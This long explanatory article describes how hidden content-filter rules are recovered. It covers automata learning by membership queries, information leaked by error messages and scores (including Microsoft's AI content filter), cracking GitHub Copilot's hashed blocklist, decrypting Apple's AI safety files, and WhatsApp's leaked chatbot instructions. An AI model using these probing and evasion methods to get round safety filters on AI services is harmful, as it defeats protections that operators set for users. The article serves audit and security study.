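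Researchers have since found algorithms that do better in practice. *Learning Automata with Name Allocation* (Frank, Milius and colleagues, 2025) lists two, TTT and L#, that may substantially reduce the number of queries. But the worst case has barely improved. *A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (2021), which introduced L#, gives a limit of the same order as Rivest and Schapire's.

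This efficiency depends on being able to choose the test messages. Someone who has only a log of blocked and delivered messages faces a much harder problem, because finding the smallest automaton that fits a fixed set of examples is NP-hard.

### The question a live filter can't answer

Anyone can make membership queries to Larder's chat room all day, but nobody outside Larder can submit an automaton and learn whether it is exactly right. The 2023 thesis *Canonical Algebraic Generators in Automata Learning* recounts Angluin's proof that membership queries alone are enough if the prober knows the number of states, but that the number of queries needed can grow exponentially with the number of states.

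The usual solution is to test the guess on a sample. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, showed how much assurance this gives. The prober draws messages at random from some source and compares the filter's answers with the automaton's. Any disagreement serves as a counterexample. If the automaton is wrong about more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the messages from that source, the chance that $q$ samples all agree is at most

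$$(1-\varepsilon)^q$$

If an automaton is wrong about more than 1 percent of messages, the prober has more than a 95 percent chance of finding an error with 299 samples. The prober needs 2,995 samples to have the same chance when the error rate is just above 0.1 percent.

A prober who makes several guesses has several chances to accept a wrong one, so later guesses need larger samples. One way to keep the total risk below $\delta$ is to allow the $i$th guess a risk of $\delta/2^i$, which takes about

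$$q_i = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{2^i}{\delta}$$

samples. For errors above 1 percent and a total risk of 5 percent, this is 369 messages for the first guess and 993 for the tenth.

The assurance applies only to the kind of message in the sample. Suppose the prober tests the initial guess, that Larder passes everything, on random seven-character strings. Only one string in about 8.25 million is a voucher code, so a test of any practical size would almost certainly miss the error. A prober who starts with a blocked code doesn't have this problem, because the code is already a counterexample.

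The same prober could miss another part of the rule. If Larder's pattern also covered old gift cards, as in `[A-Z]{2}-[0-9]{4}|GIFT[0-9]{9}`, a prober who started from KT-4821 could learn the first branch perfectly without ever sending anything that matched the second. Samples of ordinary chat wouldn't help much if members had stopped posting gift-card numbers years ago.

Choosing test messages more cleverly does not remove this risk. Angluin considered a rule that covers a single unknown string of $n$ binary digits. Each test can rule out only one string, so in the worst case the prober needs $2^n-1$ tests, or more than a million for 20 digits. An exact check is possible if the prober knows an upper limit on the number of states, but the number of tests it requires grows exponentially with the number of states that could still be undiscovered. Five undiscovered states could form a chain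 that only one five-character sequence gets through, out of about 6.6 billion possible sequences in an alphabet of 92 characters.

How much a hidden branch matters depends on the prober's purpose. An auditor who wants to know how often Larder blocks innocent messages can ignore a branch that almost no message reaches, but a researcher who wants to publish the complete rule has to find it.

### What happened with real filters

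Argyros, Stais and colleagues (2016), in *Back in Black*, tested these methods on 15 regular-expression filters from ModSecurity and PHPIDS, two web application firewalls that inspect requests to a website and reject those that look like attacks. The filters were meant to catch attempts to insert malicious code into web pages or database queries. As automata, they had between 7 and 179 states.

Ordinary L* needed too many queries because it tests every character from every state. Even with an alphabet of 92 characters, most of those tests are wasted, because when the next character in the pattern is s, the other 91 usually all have the same effect. Some character encodings have more than 65,000 symbols, and the number of queries grows in proportion to the size of the alphabet.

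The team therefore learned a symbolic automaton, in which each move has a condition such as "any digit" or "anything except s" instead of a separate entry for each character. Their learner tries a few characters from each state and assumes that the rest behave like the largest group seen so far. When a counterexample reveals an exception, the learner either corrects the condition or adds a state. The team described this as the first algorithm to learn such automata from ordinary membership and equivalence queries. Argyros's later thesis, *Symbolic Model Learning* (2019), generalised it so that users can plug in different methods for learning the conditions.

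On average, the symbolic learner needed about one-fifteenth as many queries as ordinary L*, but the saving varied widely. These are five of the 15 filters:

| States in the filter | Membership queries, ordinary L* | Membership queries, symbolic | Equivalence queries, ordinary L* | Equivalence queries, symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4,389 | 118 | 3 | 8 |
| 52 | 193,109 | 37,020 | 6 | 818 |
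| 135 | 1,077,315 | 433,177 | 24 | 4,595 |
| 164 | 2,417,741 | 118,611 | 29 | 429 |
| 179 | 770,237 | 80,283 | 14 | 1,408 |

The symbolic learner saves membership queries partly by asking more equivalence queries, which a live filter can't answer. In this experiment, the team had the filters' actual automata, so they could compare each guess with them directly, and they counted each comparison as one query when calculating the fifteenfold saving. If a prober had to replace each comparison with a sample of more than about 140 messages, the symbolic learner would need more messages than ordinary L* for the 135-state filter. This calculation is pessimistic because a prober can stop sampling at the first disagreement, and bad guesses tend to fail quickly. Still, an outsider's saving could be much smaller than fifteenfold.

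Argyros and colleagues also developed a substitute for the equivalence query, intended for security audits, that sends the filter only one message per check. The auditor supplies a grammar, a set of rules that generates all the strings the filter is supposed to stop. A program looks for a string in the grammar that the proposed automaton would pass, and sends it to the real filter. If the filter blocks the string, the auditor uses it as a counterexample to improve the automaton. If the filter passes it, the auditor has found a gap to report. The process ends when the proposed automaton blocks every string in the grammar.

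To measure how much of a filter this method recovers, the team used each filter's own pattern as the grammar. The symbolic learner recovered an average of 89.87 percent of the states, compared with 91.95 percent for ordinary L*, and needed about one thirty-fifth as many queries. For the 164-state filter, it recovered about 91 percent of the states with roughly 46,000 messages. The test was close to a best case, because a real auditor's grammar would not match the hidden pattern so closely.

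The average also includes one bad failure. Both learners recovered only 8.94 percent of the 179-state filter, or 16 states, while the symbolic learner recovered between 81 and 100 percent of each of the others. The stopping rule probably explains this. The program looks only for strings that the proposed automaton wrongly passes, so it can't detect an automaton that blocks too much. In this experiment, an automaton that blocked everything the filter did and much more would end the search. Both learners probably reached such an automaton early, and the symbolic learner stopped after about 450 messages.

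The share of states recovered is also an imperfect measure of accuracy. An automaton with a tenth of the filter's states might agree with it on most ordinary requests, and one with 95 percent of them might misclassify a common phrase.

The team also learned models of the programs that Twitter and Facebook used to make special characters safe for display on a web page. The two models matched, but the team warned that some untested string might still produce different results. According to the slides Argyros and colleagues presented, the ModSecurity and PHPIDS firewalls also had anomaly detection that didn't use regular expressions, so a perfect model of their patterns would not have predicted every block by a live firewall.

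### What patterns add to the learning cost

A prober who has isolated a keyword has nothing more to learn about that entry, but a pattern takes extra work. A prober who has isolated KT-4821 and suspects a fixed format could replace each of its seven characters, one at a time, with a different capital letter, a lower-case letter, a digit and a punctuation mark. Larder would block six of these 28 queries, and the results would be enough for a good guess at the rule. Trying all 91 alternatives in each position would take 637 queries, of which Larder would block 86. Both tests take far fewer queries than the 6,000 or so for L*, because the prober has guessed the form of the rule in advance. That guess could be wrong, and neither test would reveal the gift-card branch.

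Complicated patterns take more queries to learn, but how much that deters a prober depends on the service. The symbolic learner's 118,611 membership queries for the 164-state filter would take about 33 hours at one per second. At $0.40 per thousand calls, the price Microsoft charged for its moderation service, they would cost about $47. On WeChat, where test accounts were scarce, that many queries would be impractical. L* also depends on correct answers. If noise flips a single cell of the table, two rows that should be identical can differ, and the prober infers a state that the filter doesn't have.

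So secrecy protects a complicated pattern better than a single word, and protects the pattern's rare branches best. That protection disappears if the pattern leaks, as Apple's filter files did, because the rare branches are then as easy to read as the common ones.

But the main advantage of a pattern over a word is that it covers more variants, and it does so even when it isn't secret. A spammer who knew Larder's voucher rule would still have to disguise the code. Testing one disguise takes one query, whether the pattern has eight states or 164.

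## What do error messages and response differences give away?

The methods described so far use only whether the filter blocked each test message. Many filters return more detail, usually to help developers or honest users, and this can save a prober a lot of queries. A response that quotes the matching word makes isolation unnecessary, but a broad category such as "advertising" hardly speeds it up.

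### Measuring feedback in bits

A response that can take $r$ different forms carries at most $\log_2 r$ bits, so a bare yes or no carries at most one. Microsoft's content filter for AI models, as documented in mid-2026, grades text as safe, low, medium or high in each of four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. That allows $4^4 = 256$ different responses, or up to eight bits. Developers who call Microsoft's text-screening service directly can ask for eight levels instead of four, which raises the limit to 12 bits.

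A response carries that much only if every form is equally likely. Otherwise the average is lower:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the chance of the $i$th form. If a filter blocks one message in 100, its answer about a random message carries about 0.08 bits, because the prober could nearly always have guessed it. Likewise, if ordinary text is rated "safe" in all four categories nearly every time, the ratings reveal far less than eight bits. Halving a blocked message is efficient because each answer is close to a coin toss and so gives almost a full bit.

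Bits measure the amount of information and not its usefulness. A violence grade, however fine, won't help anyone find "marzipan" on Larder's blocklist.

### What a response can reveal

A response reveals the most when it includes the rule that was matched. When a text matches a customer's blocklist, Microsoft's service returns the name of the list and the identifier and text of the matching entry. If Larder used this service and showed its members the raw response, the author of the 1,024-word essay would need one query instead of ten to learn that "marzipan" was the problem.

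Enumeration would also be faster if every response listed all the matches. With pooled testing, finding 1,000 forbidden terms among a million candidates took almost 12,000 queries, of which the filter blocked roughly 5,500. With full lists of matches, the prober could send the candidates in batches of 512 and finish after 1,954 messages. The filter would block only about 780 of those if the forbidden terms were scattered at random.

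A numeric score shows whether a change to a message helped, even though it doesn't identify what triggered the block. Larder's classifier gives message C, "Does code KT-4821 work on Copperpan?", a score of 0.87 and blocks anything from 0.80 upwards. Suppose that removing "on Copperpan" lowers the score to 0.84, removing "code" lowers it to 0.81, and removing both lowers it to 0.78, which passes. A sender who sees only "message not sent" after each single change may conclude that neither mattered, but the score would show that both did. Coarse levels would hide these differences. With four equal bands, all four versions of the message would be in the top one.

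Feedback on messages that pass can be especially useful to a prober, who gets it without having a query flagged. Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)* explains that developers can receive grades even for categories and levels they have set the filter not to block. The user's prompt and the model's output get separate grades, and optional detectors add further results, such as whether the prompt looked like an attack or the output contained personal information. Microsoft provides this feedback to help developers understand what the filter did.

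Different error codes and response times can also reveal which part of a system blocked a message. Customers can set Microsoft's service to skip its classification models once a blocklist matches, which would probably make the response arrive sooner. An app that showed every blocked user the same message might therefore still reveal, by its speed, that a blocklist was responsible, although a prober would have to repeat the measurement because network delays vary.

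A prober who knows which layer blocked a request knows what kind of rule to look for. Researchers who studied layered AI safeguards reported in 2025 that revealing the layer helps an attacker.

### CleanFeed, a filter that exposed its own list

BT, one of Britain's largest internet providers, introduced a system called CleanFeed in June 2004 to stop its customers from reaching indecent images of children. The list of blocked pages came from the Internet Watch Foundation, which runs a British hotline for reporting such images. The list needed to stay secret because people could use it to find the images, a concern that has little to do with evading the filter.

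To keep costs down, CleanFeed worked in two stages. BT's network first compared the destination of each web request with the network addresses of the listed sites, and diverted matching requests to a separate machine called a proxy. The proxy then checked the exact page against the list. It returned a standard "page unavailable" error for listed pages and fetched everything else as usual.

BT's diversion of traffic to a proxy revealed that it was blocking pages, even though the error message didn't. *Failures in a Hybrid Content Blocking System* (Clayton, 2005) showed that network responses differed depending on whether traffic went to the proxy or straight to its destination. A customer could use this difference to find which addresses BT was diverting, without opening any pages.

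Clayton, a computer scientist at Cambridge, tested a block of 256 addresses at one Russian hosting company and found that BT was diverting traffic to 17 of them. A public directory listed 91 websites at nine of these addresses and none at the other eight. The result was less precise than the list itself, because one address can host many sites and BT diverted traffic for all of them. Clayton didn't open any of the sites, because fetching images of child sexual abuse is a serious crime in the UK. He had proposed adding a legal test site to the list so he could test ways to evade the filter, but was refused permission.

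Each test gave Clayton at most one bit, but he tested up to 98 addresses per second over a dial-up connection. He calculated that testing all 8.3 million Russian addresses would take just under 24 hours and cost less than £15. Restricting a filter to yes/no answers therefore gives little protection if people can send millions of queries. A WeChat test also gives at most one bit, but a shortage of accounts limits how many tests people can run.

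Clayton considered several remedies. BT could have put a proxy in front of the stage that diverted traffic, but this was expensive. It could have diverted whole blocks of 256 addresses, so that a prober's results would include many more innocent sites. Blocking at random would have slowed the prober down, but Clayton thought it perverse to defend a filter by making it fail on purpose. The easiest remedy was to look for signs of scanning in the proxy's logs and disconnect the customers responsible. A prober might have lost several accounts this way before learning to avoid detection.

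A few days after Clayton presented the paper, Brightview, a company with a similar filter, announced that its system had been vulnerable to the same test and had been fixed. The fix took one line of configuration and stopped that exact test, but Clayton then found another difference between the proxy's responses and those of real websites. He concluded that an operator can make this kind of test harder but can't prevent it.

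### Google's advertising keywords

The Markup's investigation of Google's advertising portal also depended on differences in the data behind the page, which ordinary users couldn't see. The Markup reported that this data took four forms: a full set of suggestions, an empty result with labels, a completely empty result, and a partial result with one broken video entry.

The reporters had already searched for random strings of letters and found that a labelled empty result meant no matching videos. To find out what a block looked like, they tried 150 keywords based on YouTube's own examples of forbidden content, and 75.3 percent returned the completely empty result. They needed this calibration because the difference between the two results would not have shown which one meant a block.

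The Markup's *How We Discovered Google’s Social Justice Blocklist for YouTube Ad Placements* (2021) reports that Google blocked "Muslim fashion" but not "Christian fashion", "Jewish fashion" or "Buddhist fashion", which looks like a mistake. On screen, the block would have looked like a shortage of videos about Muslim fashion, but Google's responses differed between blocked terms and terms with no matching videos. While the reporters were discussing their findings with outside experts, before they contacted Google, it blocked the other three phrases too.

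After the reporters contacted Google, it blocked 32 more of their social and racial justice terms and made the new blocks look like searches with no matching videos. Google said it doesn't disclose how it develops its enforcement tools so that bad actors can't get around its rules, according to a Verge report quoted on the blog Joe.My.God. (2021). Making the responses identical probably did little to stop them. An advertiser who tries a new spelling only needs to know whether videos appear, and the portal can't hide that without becoming useless. The change mainly affected auditors, who need to know why a search found nothing.

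The reporters could still tell that Google had blocked the 32 extra terms because the same searches had returned videos in November 2020. It is also hard to believe that YouTube has no videos related to "civil rights", one of the newly blocked terms. But an auditor who tests an obscure term for the first time now has very little evidence of whether it is blocked, and The Markup concluded that nobody could know for certain which terms Google blocked.

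### Spam scores that reached the sender

Proofpoint Email Protection, a commercial email filter, added spam scores to email headers, the technical lines that mail programs normally hide. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, warns that an attacker could collect these scores, use them to build a copy of the filter's model, and learn from the copy how to write emails that score better. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, the finding comes from a 2019 talk at DerbyCon, a security conference.

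The scores were meant for Proofpoint's customers, who used them to see how the filter had rated a message. But they could reach outsiders by accident if someone emailed an address that didn't exist and the customer's mail server returned the message with the scores attached. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) recommended rejecting such emails earlier, so that nothing went back to the sender. Customers could also remove the scores, which Proofpoint said would not make the filter less effective.

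Proofpoint rated the problem as low severity, at 3.7 out of 10. It said that the copied score was an intermediate value that didn't directly determine whether an email was blocked. It also said that it updated its spam rules every five minutes, and that most customers also used a newer engine with separate, constantly updated scoring for each recipient. These are good reasons to expect a copy to become outdated or to miss some blocks. But Proofpoint had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, and neither its response nor the NIST entry includes a measurement of how many unwanted emails the copy would have helped get through.

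The recommended fix was for Proofpoint to stop giving senders the detailed scores, though administrators could still see them. Developers can likewise record Microsoft's grades and matched blocklist entries in a private log while showing users something simpler.

### What less feedback costs

Users who are blocked by mistake need some of the same information as probers. A Larder member who sees only "message not sent" after asking about cracked marzipan can't tell whether to reword the question, complain or try again later. A determined prober would find the blocked word within a few queries, but most bakers would probably give up.

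Even developers can be unable to tell whether the filter or the language model refused a request. In *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, a post on Microsoft's help forum, Mujtaba (2026) complained that the service was refusing harmless requests about booking medical appointments. Setting two of the filter's categories to their least strict level had no effect. The refusal was a generic apology, so it may have come from the model, in which case no filter setting would have helped. A response that identified the source of the refusal could have settled this at once.

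Knowing the reason for a block doesn't guarantee a remedy. In another post on the forum, *Azure OpenAI*, Müller (2025) described a service that transcribed therapy sessions for licensed clinicians, and said Microsoft's filter kept blocking the transcripts under the self-harm category. Because Müller knew the category, he or she could explain why the block was wrong and ask for an exception, but the request had produced no visible change. Both posts are unverified complaints, and they don't show how common such blocks are.

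Secrecy also makes it harder to challenge a policy as a whole. Advertisers use blocklists from "brand safety" companies, which try to keep ads away from embarrassing content. Nandini Jammi, who runs the consulting firm Check My Ads, told The Markup that nobody could challenge such a company's decisions because nobody could see them.

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to give users a clear and specific reason when it removes or restricts their content for being illegal or breaking its terms. The service must identify the law or term it relied on and say whether it used automated tools, but the article doesn't explicitly require it to reveal a keyword or score. The article also exempts deceptive high-volume commercial content, so a service doesn't have to give most spammers a reason.

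### Explaining a block without revealing the rule

A service can choose from many levels of detail between silence and the full rule. These are four responses that Larder could give to the sender of message C, assuming that it gives only one reason per message and rounds scores to two decimal places:

| Response | Possible responses to any message, including "sent" | Limit in bits |
|---|---|---|
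| "Not sent" | 2 | 1.0 |
| "Not sent: advertising" (the other category is "unwelcome topic") | 3 | 1.6 |
| "Not sent: voucher pattern" (or any of Larder's three other blocking rules) | 5 | 2.3 |
| "Not sent: score 0.87" | 101 | 6.7 |

The broad category is a good compromise for message C. An honest sender learns that the question looked like an advertisement, and can reword it or object. A prober learns little, because the regular expression and the classifier both come under "advertising" and the response doesn't show which one acted. This works only if Larder groups its rules by subject. If it used categories such as "pattern match" and "automated assessment" instead, a prober would learn which layer to study, and an honest sender would learn almost nothing.

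A category doesn't speed up isolation either. Every blocked piece of the marzipan essay would return "unwelcome topic", so finding the word would still take ten queries. The category could help somewhat with enumeration, since a prober who knows the subject of a rule can test related words first.

Returning the score is much harder to justify. It helps a prober more than any other response in the table, and an honest sender who learns that a message scored 0.87 still doesn't know what was wrong with it.

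Whether to quote the matched word is a harder decision. It is the most useful explanation an honest sender could get, and hiding "marzipan" does little to protect Larder when anyone can find it in ten queries. But showing every match would cut the work of recovering a long list to about a sixth. Larder could show only one match at a time, or give the exact word only to people who appeal, so that a prober would have to spend time and perhaps use up an account to get each extra detail.

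Operators can give users some explanation for a block even when the list is highly sensitive. Telenor, a Norwegian internet provider, introduced a filter for child abuse images in October 2004. Clayton noted that BT returned an ordinary error, while Telenor showed a page with information about the filter and a link to the police. Visitors learned that the site they had requested was on the list, but the page didn't name any others.

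## How do rule files leak, and does hashing or encrypting them help?

Rule files leak mostly because many filters run on users' devices, so the rules must be stored there too. Sometimes an operator also publishes internal text by accident. Encryption slows down the device's owner but seldom keeps the rules secret for good. Hashing, which replaces each entry with a code computed from it, does very little to protect ordinary words, because anyone with the file can guess words and check them in private.

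### Rules on the user's own machine

Filtering on the device works offline, is quick, and doesn't require sending private text to a server. But the program must be able to apply the rules, so they have to be on a machine that the user controls.

Suppose Larder moves its forty-word blocklist into its phone app and encrypts the file, scrambling it so that only someone with the right key can read it. The app has to unscramble the list before it can compare anything, so it needs the key too. Encryption works well against a stranger who steals a file without its key, but the person Larder wants to keep out owns the phone that holds both. If Larder hides the key somewhere in the app, a skilled person might need a few days to find it, but only one person has to find it, and that person can then post all forty words.

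TOM-Skype, the Chinese version of Skype, is an early example. It downloaded encrypted keyword lists and checked users' chat messages against them. In 2011 Jeffrey Knockel and two colleagues decrypted the lists. Some keywords caused the program to report a message without blocking it, so a prober who watched only for missing messages would never have found them. Breaking the encryption also let the researchers follow changes to the lists as they kept collecting them.

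Apple's AI features provide two more recent cases. In August 2024 a Reddit user found readable system prompts in a test version of macOS. The prompts covered tasks such as drafting email replies. Tsai's *Apple’s Hidden AI Prompts* collects press reports of the discovery. One describes a folder of 29 files, several containing a few sentences of plain English.

Willison (2024), in *macOS 15.1 Beta 1*, reproduces a set of instructions that appears to belong to a safety filter for an image generator. The instructions tell a model to label each request safe or unsafe and to list which of twelve categories, including drugs, gore, hate and weapons, an unsafe request falls into. The categories reveal which subjects Apple was worried about, but not exactly which requests the model would label unsafe. For example, the word "weapons" doesn't show whether a picture of a cake knife would pass.

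A readable prompt may be only part of the rule, because the model's training may matter as much. Willison first took the prompts as a sign that Apple wasn't using specially tuned models for these tasks, then added a correction because a developer can tune a model to work with one particular prompt.

In 2025 a GitHub user called BlueFalconHD published decrypted copies of safety files for Apple's AI features. The files contained explicit rules that rejected text containing an exact phrase, replaced one phrase with another, or used regular expressions to catch variants. These were different files from the prompts discovered earlier, so the two cases don't show that Apple encrypted anything in response to that discovery.

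The rules covered more than safety. On the technology forum Hacker News, the commenter trebligdivad noticed that one file combined many rules about death with rules for capitalizing Apple's brand names correctly. Another commenter remarked that a common euphemism for death seemed to be missing, which could be checked by searching the text file without sending any queries.

Owners can also tamper with a filter on their own machine. According to one report that Tsai quotes, users couldn't alter the prompt files, but a reader asked what would happen if somebody overrode the computer's protection and removed the safety instructions. A person who can do that doesn't need to learn the rules. Larder could defend against a modified app by checking messages again on its server. The copy on the phone would then add little except speed, and it would still reveal the list.

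A more secure design would put the list inside a locked chip that compares text and releases only the result. The owner would then have to work out the list by testing text against the chip. Unless the chip limited the number of tests, the owner could run millions at home without Larder seeing any.

### Why hashing protects words so poorly

A hash function turns text of any length into a fixed-length value. The same text always gives the same value, and a good hash function makes it impractical to work backwards from the value to the text. Larder's app could store forty hashes instead of forty words, hash each word a member types, and look for a match. Anyone who opened the file would see only meaningless strings.

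But the owner of the phone can do what the app does. The owner can hash every word in a large dictionary and see which results are on the list. At a billion hashes a second, ten million words take a hundredth of a second. A longer blocklist hardly slows this down, because a computer can look up each result without comparing it to every stored hash in turn. Sending the same ten million words to Larder's chat room at one per second would take nearly four months, and Larder could count every blocked one.

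A hash protects a text only as well as the text resists guessing. Picking one word from ten million gives at most

$$\log_2 10{,}000{,}000 \approx 23.3$$

bits of uncertainty. A random 128-bit key has so many possible values that trying them all at the same speed would take about $10^{22}$ years. An operator can't fill a blocklist with strings like that, since a word filter is useful only if it contains words that people actually type.

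### GitHub Copilot's 1,170 hashes

GitHub Copilot suggests code while a programmer types. In 2021 Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, found that it came with a list of 1,170 hashed terms and set out to recover them. He published an add-on, *JtR cracker for Copilot slur list hash format* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2021), that lets the password-guessing program John the Ripper test candidate terms against this kind of hash.

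The code shows how simple the hash was. It starts from a fixed number, $h_0 = 352{,}960{,}512$, and updates it once for each character:

$$h_i = (33\,h_{i-1} \bmod 2^{32}) \oplus c_i$$

Here $c_i$ is the number that represents the $i$th character, and $\oplus$ is bitwise XOR, which gives 1 wherever the bits of two numbers differ and 0 elsewhere. The result is 32 bits long. For example, "password" becomes 5e69d01f in hexadecimal.

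The hash is so short that a match doesn't prove a recovered word is the one GitHub chose. The hash has about 4.3 billion possible values, and there are about 209 billion strings of eight lowercase letters, so on average 49 of those strings share each value. Dolan-Gavitt's code therefore marks its matches as inexact.

For dictionary words the doubt is much smaller. If the hash spreads candidates roughly evenly, the number of accidental matches to expect from $N$ wrong candidates and $d$ stored hashes is

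$$\frac{N d}{2^{32}} = \frac{10{,}000{,}000 \times 1{,}170}{4{,}294{,}967{,}296} \approx 2.7$$

So a search through ten million words would produce about three false entries among perhaps a thousand real ones. A reader could probably spot some of them, since a slur is a more likely entry than a harmless word. Testing the doubtful ones on the filter wouldn't help, because a filter that compares hashes also blocks every accidental match. The false entries don't matter to an evader, who cares only about what the filter blocks, but they matter to a journalist who wants to report which words a company selected.

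*Banned*, an article from Dolan-Gavitt's university, NYU, reports that besides slurs, the list contained "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist". Dolan-Gavitt called the approach unsophisticated and thought some entries looked more like an attempt to avoid embarrassment than to protect users from offensive text. The recovery of these political words is the easiest to trust, because they are common and would appear early in any list of guesses.

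Hashed web addresses are not much harder to recover by guessing than hashed words. An address can be long and odd, but most website names are on public record, so a guesser can start from directories of existing sites. Germany's federal agency for media harmful to young people, then known as the BPjM, supplied a confidential list of around 3,000 addresses in hashed form for use in products such as home routers. In 2014 an anonymous person published nearly the whole list in readable form.

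GitHub could have made the recovered words less certain by using an even shorter hash. A 16-bit hash has only 65,536 possible values, so about 150 words from a ten-million-word dictionary would match each one. But the filter would then block almost 2 percent of all words by accident, and the secrecy would still be weak because an obvious insult would be easy to pick out from 150 otherwise harmless words.

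### Salts and slow hashes

Password systems add two protections to hashing, and both help a blocklist less than they help passwords.

A salt is a random value that the operator mixes into the text before hashing it, which prevents an attacker from hashing a dictionary once and using the results against every list that relies on the same hash function. However, the app needs the salt to check messages, so anyone with a copy of the app can read the salt and rehash the dictionary in a hundredth of a second. A separate salt for each entry is somewhat better, because the attacker then has to hash every candidate again for each entry.

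A slow hash is designed to take a lot of computation. If each hash takes a hundredth of a second, someone logging in with a password will barely notice the delay, but ten million guesses will take over a day. However, a filter has to hash every word of every message, whereas a login requires only one hash.

The table compares the options for a list of 1,170 entries and a twenty-word message, assuming that the user and the guesser have equally fast machines and that a fast hash takes a billionth of a second.

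| Protection | Checking one message | Testing ten million words |
|---|---|---|
| Fast hash, with one salt or none | Negligible | 0.01 seconds |
| Fast hash, separate salt for each entry | Negligible | 12 seconds |
| Slow hash, with one salt or none | 0.2 seconds | 28 hours |
| Slow hash, separate salt for each entry | 3.9 minutes | 3.7 years |

In every row, the guesser does 500,000 times as much work as the user. If $N$ is the number of candidates and $w$ the number of words in a message, the ratio is always

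$$\frac{N}{w} = \frac{10{,}000{,}000}{20} = 500{,}000$$

Changing the hash or the salts slows the app and the guesser by the same factor. The guesser needs to do the work only once, and can rent more machines. A thousand processors would cut 3.7 years of guessing to about a day and a half, while every user would still wait nearly four minutes to send a message. An app could make a slow hash more bearable by storing its results for common words, but the 28 hours in the third row would still not be much protection.

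Slow hashes are useful when the entries are already hard to guess. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives $10^{16}$ possible four-word sequences. Testing all of them would take 116 days with the fast hash and about three million years with the slow one, so a blocklist of long, unusual phrases could benefit a lot. But the phrases people write are far more predictable than random words, and someone trying to recover the list can use slogans, song lyrics and headlines from the web as guesses.

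Hashing also works only for exact matches. Changing one letter changes the hash, so the operator must either store a hash for each variant or convert variants to a standard form before hashing. Larder could hash all 6,760,000 possible voucher codes, but if it used a fast hash, anyone who guessed the format could recover the entire set in less than a hundredth of a second. If Larder shipped the regular expression instead, it would have to be in a form the app could run, so the phone's owner could read it.

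### Moving the list to a server

It is more effective to keep the list on a server and send the server only the text that needs checking. Anyone probing the list then has to query the server, subject to account limits, and the operator has a chance to notice. This doesn't guarantee secrecy, as Clayton's rapid scan of CleanFeed showed.

GitHub has done at least some of this. According to GitHub's Trust Center, a page from about 2023, the Copilot extension assembles a request on the programmer's machine and sends it to a GitHub server, which passes it to the model. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, says the checks before the request reaches the model include screening for toxic or inappropriate language and for attempts to hack the model. GitHub's documentation for code suggestions defines content filtering as scanning prompts and responses for harmful, offensive or insecure content. For Copilot's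 chat feature, GitHub adds off-topic content to that list.

Those descriptions give categories but no words, though users have noticed what looks like word matching. In *Copilot stops working on gender*, an undated discussion on GitHub's own forum, one user complained that Copilot stopped making suggestions in code that contained words such as "gender" or "sex", and reported this as a bug because it was "unexpected and undocumented". Another, who worked in fashion, pointed out that age and gender were basic to the industry's data. The users blamed a list of banned words and may well have been right, but their reports don't establish whether the 2021 list was responsible or whether any of it is still in use.

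Server-side matching also has drawbacks. According to GitHub's Trust Center, Copilot's business version doesn't work without an active internet connection. The problem is harder for a service that promises private messaging, because sending every message to a server for checking would undermine that promise.

A server can use a list too large for a user's device. Copilot, for example, has an optional filter that suppresses suggestions if about 150 characters match public code on GitHub. GitHub publishes that threshold, and customers who switch the filter on have no reason to evade it.

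### Instructions in WhatsApp's help pages

An operator that keeps its rules off users' devices can still publish them by mistake. On 8 October 2026, Dan Saltman's company Redact, which sells tools for deleting personal data, found text in WhatsApp's online help pages that was never displayed on screen. Saltman (2026), in *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator*, reports that the company then read all 545 pages linked from the help centre and found 102 hidden blocks on 80 of them.

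WhatsApp told WIRED that these were instructions for its support chatbot and had appeared in the pages because of a bug. They amounted to system-prompt rules, but they leaked through a website rather than the chatbot's output. Saltman considered most of them harmless. According to Infobae's *Un fallo expuso instrucciones secretas del chatbot de WhatsApp* (2026), which relays WIRED's reporting, one instruction was to treat a user's deafness as background information rather than as the support request, and another was not to mention features that weren't yet public.

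Two blocks were more troubling. WhatsApp lets people delete an account only from inside the app, on their main phone and with a working number. A visible note explained that people who had lost access could wait for the account to expire, which generally takes 120 days without use, or 365 in the United States. The hidden text beneath it instructed the chatbot not to recommend contacting any data protection authority or suggest that WhatsApp could delete the account manually. On another page, the hidden text instructed the chatbot not to refer to privacy laws when a user mentioned lawyers, courts or legal action, even if the user had brought up those laws.

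A WhatsApp spokesperson told WIRED that the company wanted its support chatbots to give advice about WhatsApp and "not to offer legal advice". That is a sensible reason to stop a chatbot from interpreting a statute, but a weaker one for not mentioning the regulator, because, as Saltman points out, WhatsApp tells people in its European privacy policy that they can complain to one.

Probing would have been a poor way to discover these rules. A chatbot that leaves out the regulator still gives an answer that looks complete, with no error or refusal. A prober would have had to ask about lost accounts many times, notice what never came up, and work out whether WhatsApp had forbidden it or the model just didn't tend to mention it. The leaked text establishes what WhatsApp instructed, but only the chatbot's replies could show how consistently it followed the instructions.

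The hidden text was still there on the evening of 15 October, and Saltman found it gone early on 18 October. The Internet Archive, which stores copies of web pages, had saved a version dated 9 October. RBC-Ukraine's *Скандальний злив коду* (2026) reports that journalists checked archived copies from that date and confirmed the instructions, so Redact's account isn't the only evidence. Infobae reports that the spokesperson didn't say how long the text had been exposed or whether other companies' chatbots had read it.

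### What a leak offers that probing doesn't

Anyone who obtains a leaked file can read the complete list, including any regular expressions and keyword combinations exactly as the operator wrote them. If the list is hashed, they have to guess the entries and may never recover some.

Reading a file also produces no flagged queries, so the operator may not learn of a leak until somebody publishes the file, and an evader has good reason not to publish it. There have probably been other leaks that never became public.

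However, the file is complete only for the layer it came from. Copilot's 1,170 hashes would not show what a separate filter on GitHub's servers blocked, and Apple's prompts did not include what the model had learned in training. A live filter's responses reflect all its layers together.

A leaked list, like one recovered by probing, also starts to go out of date the day somebody copies it. Checking an old leaked list takes relatively few queries, though, because the candidates are already known. Retesting 1,170 single words on a reliable filter takes 1,170 queries. A random sample of 100 would estimate the share still active to within about ten percentage points, but it wouldn't reveal any additions.

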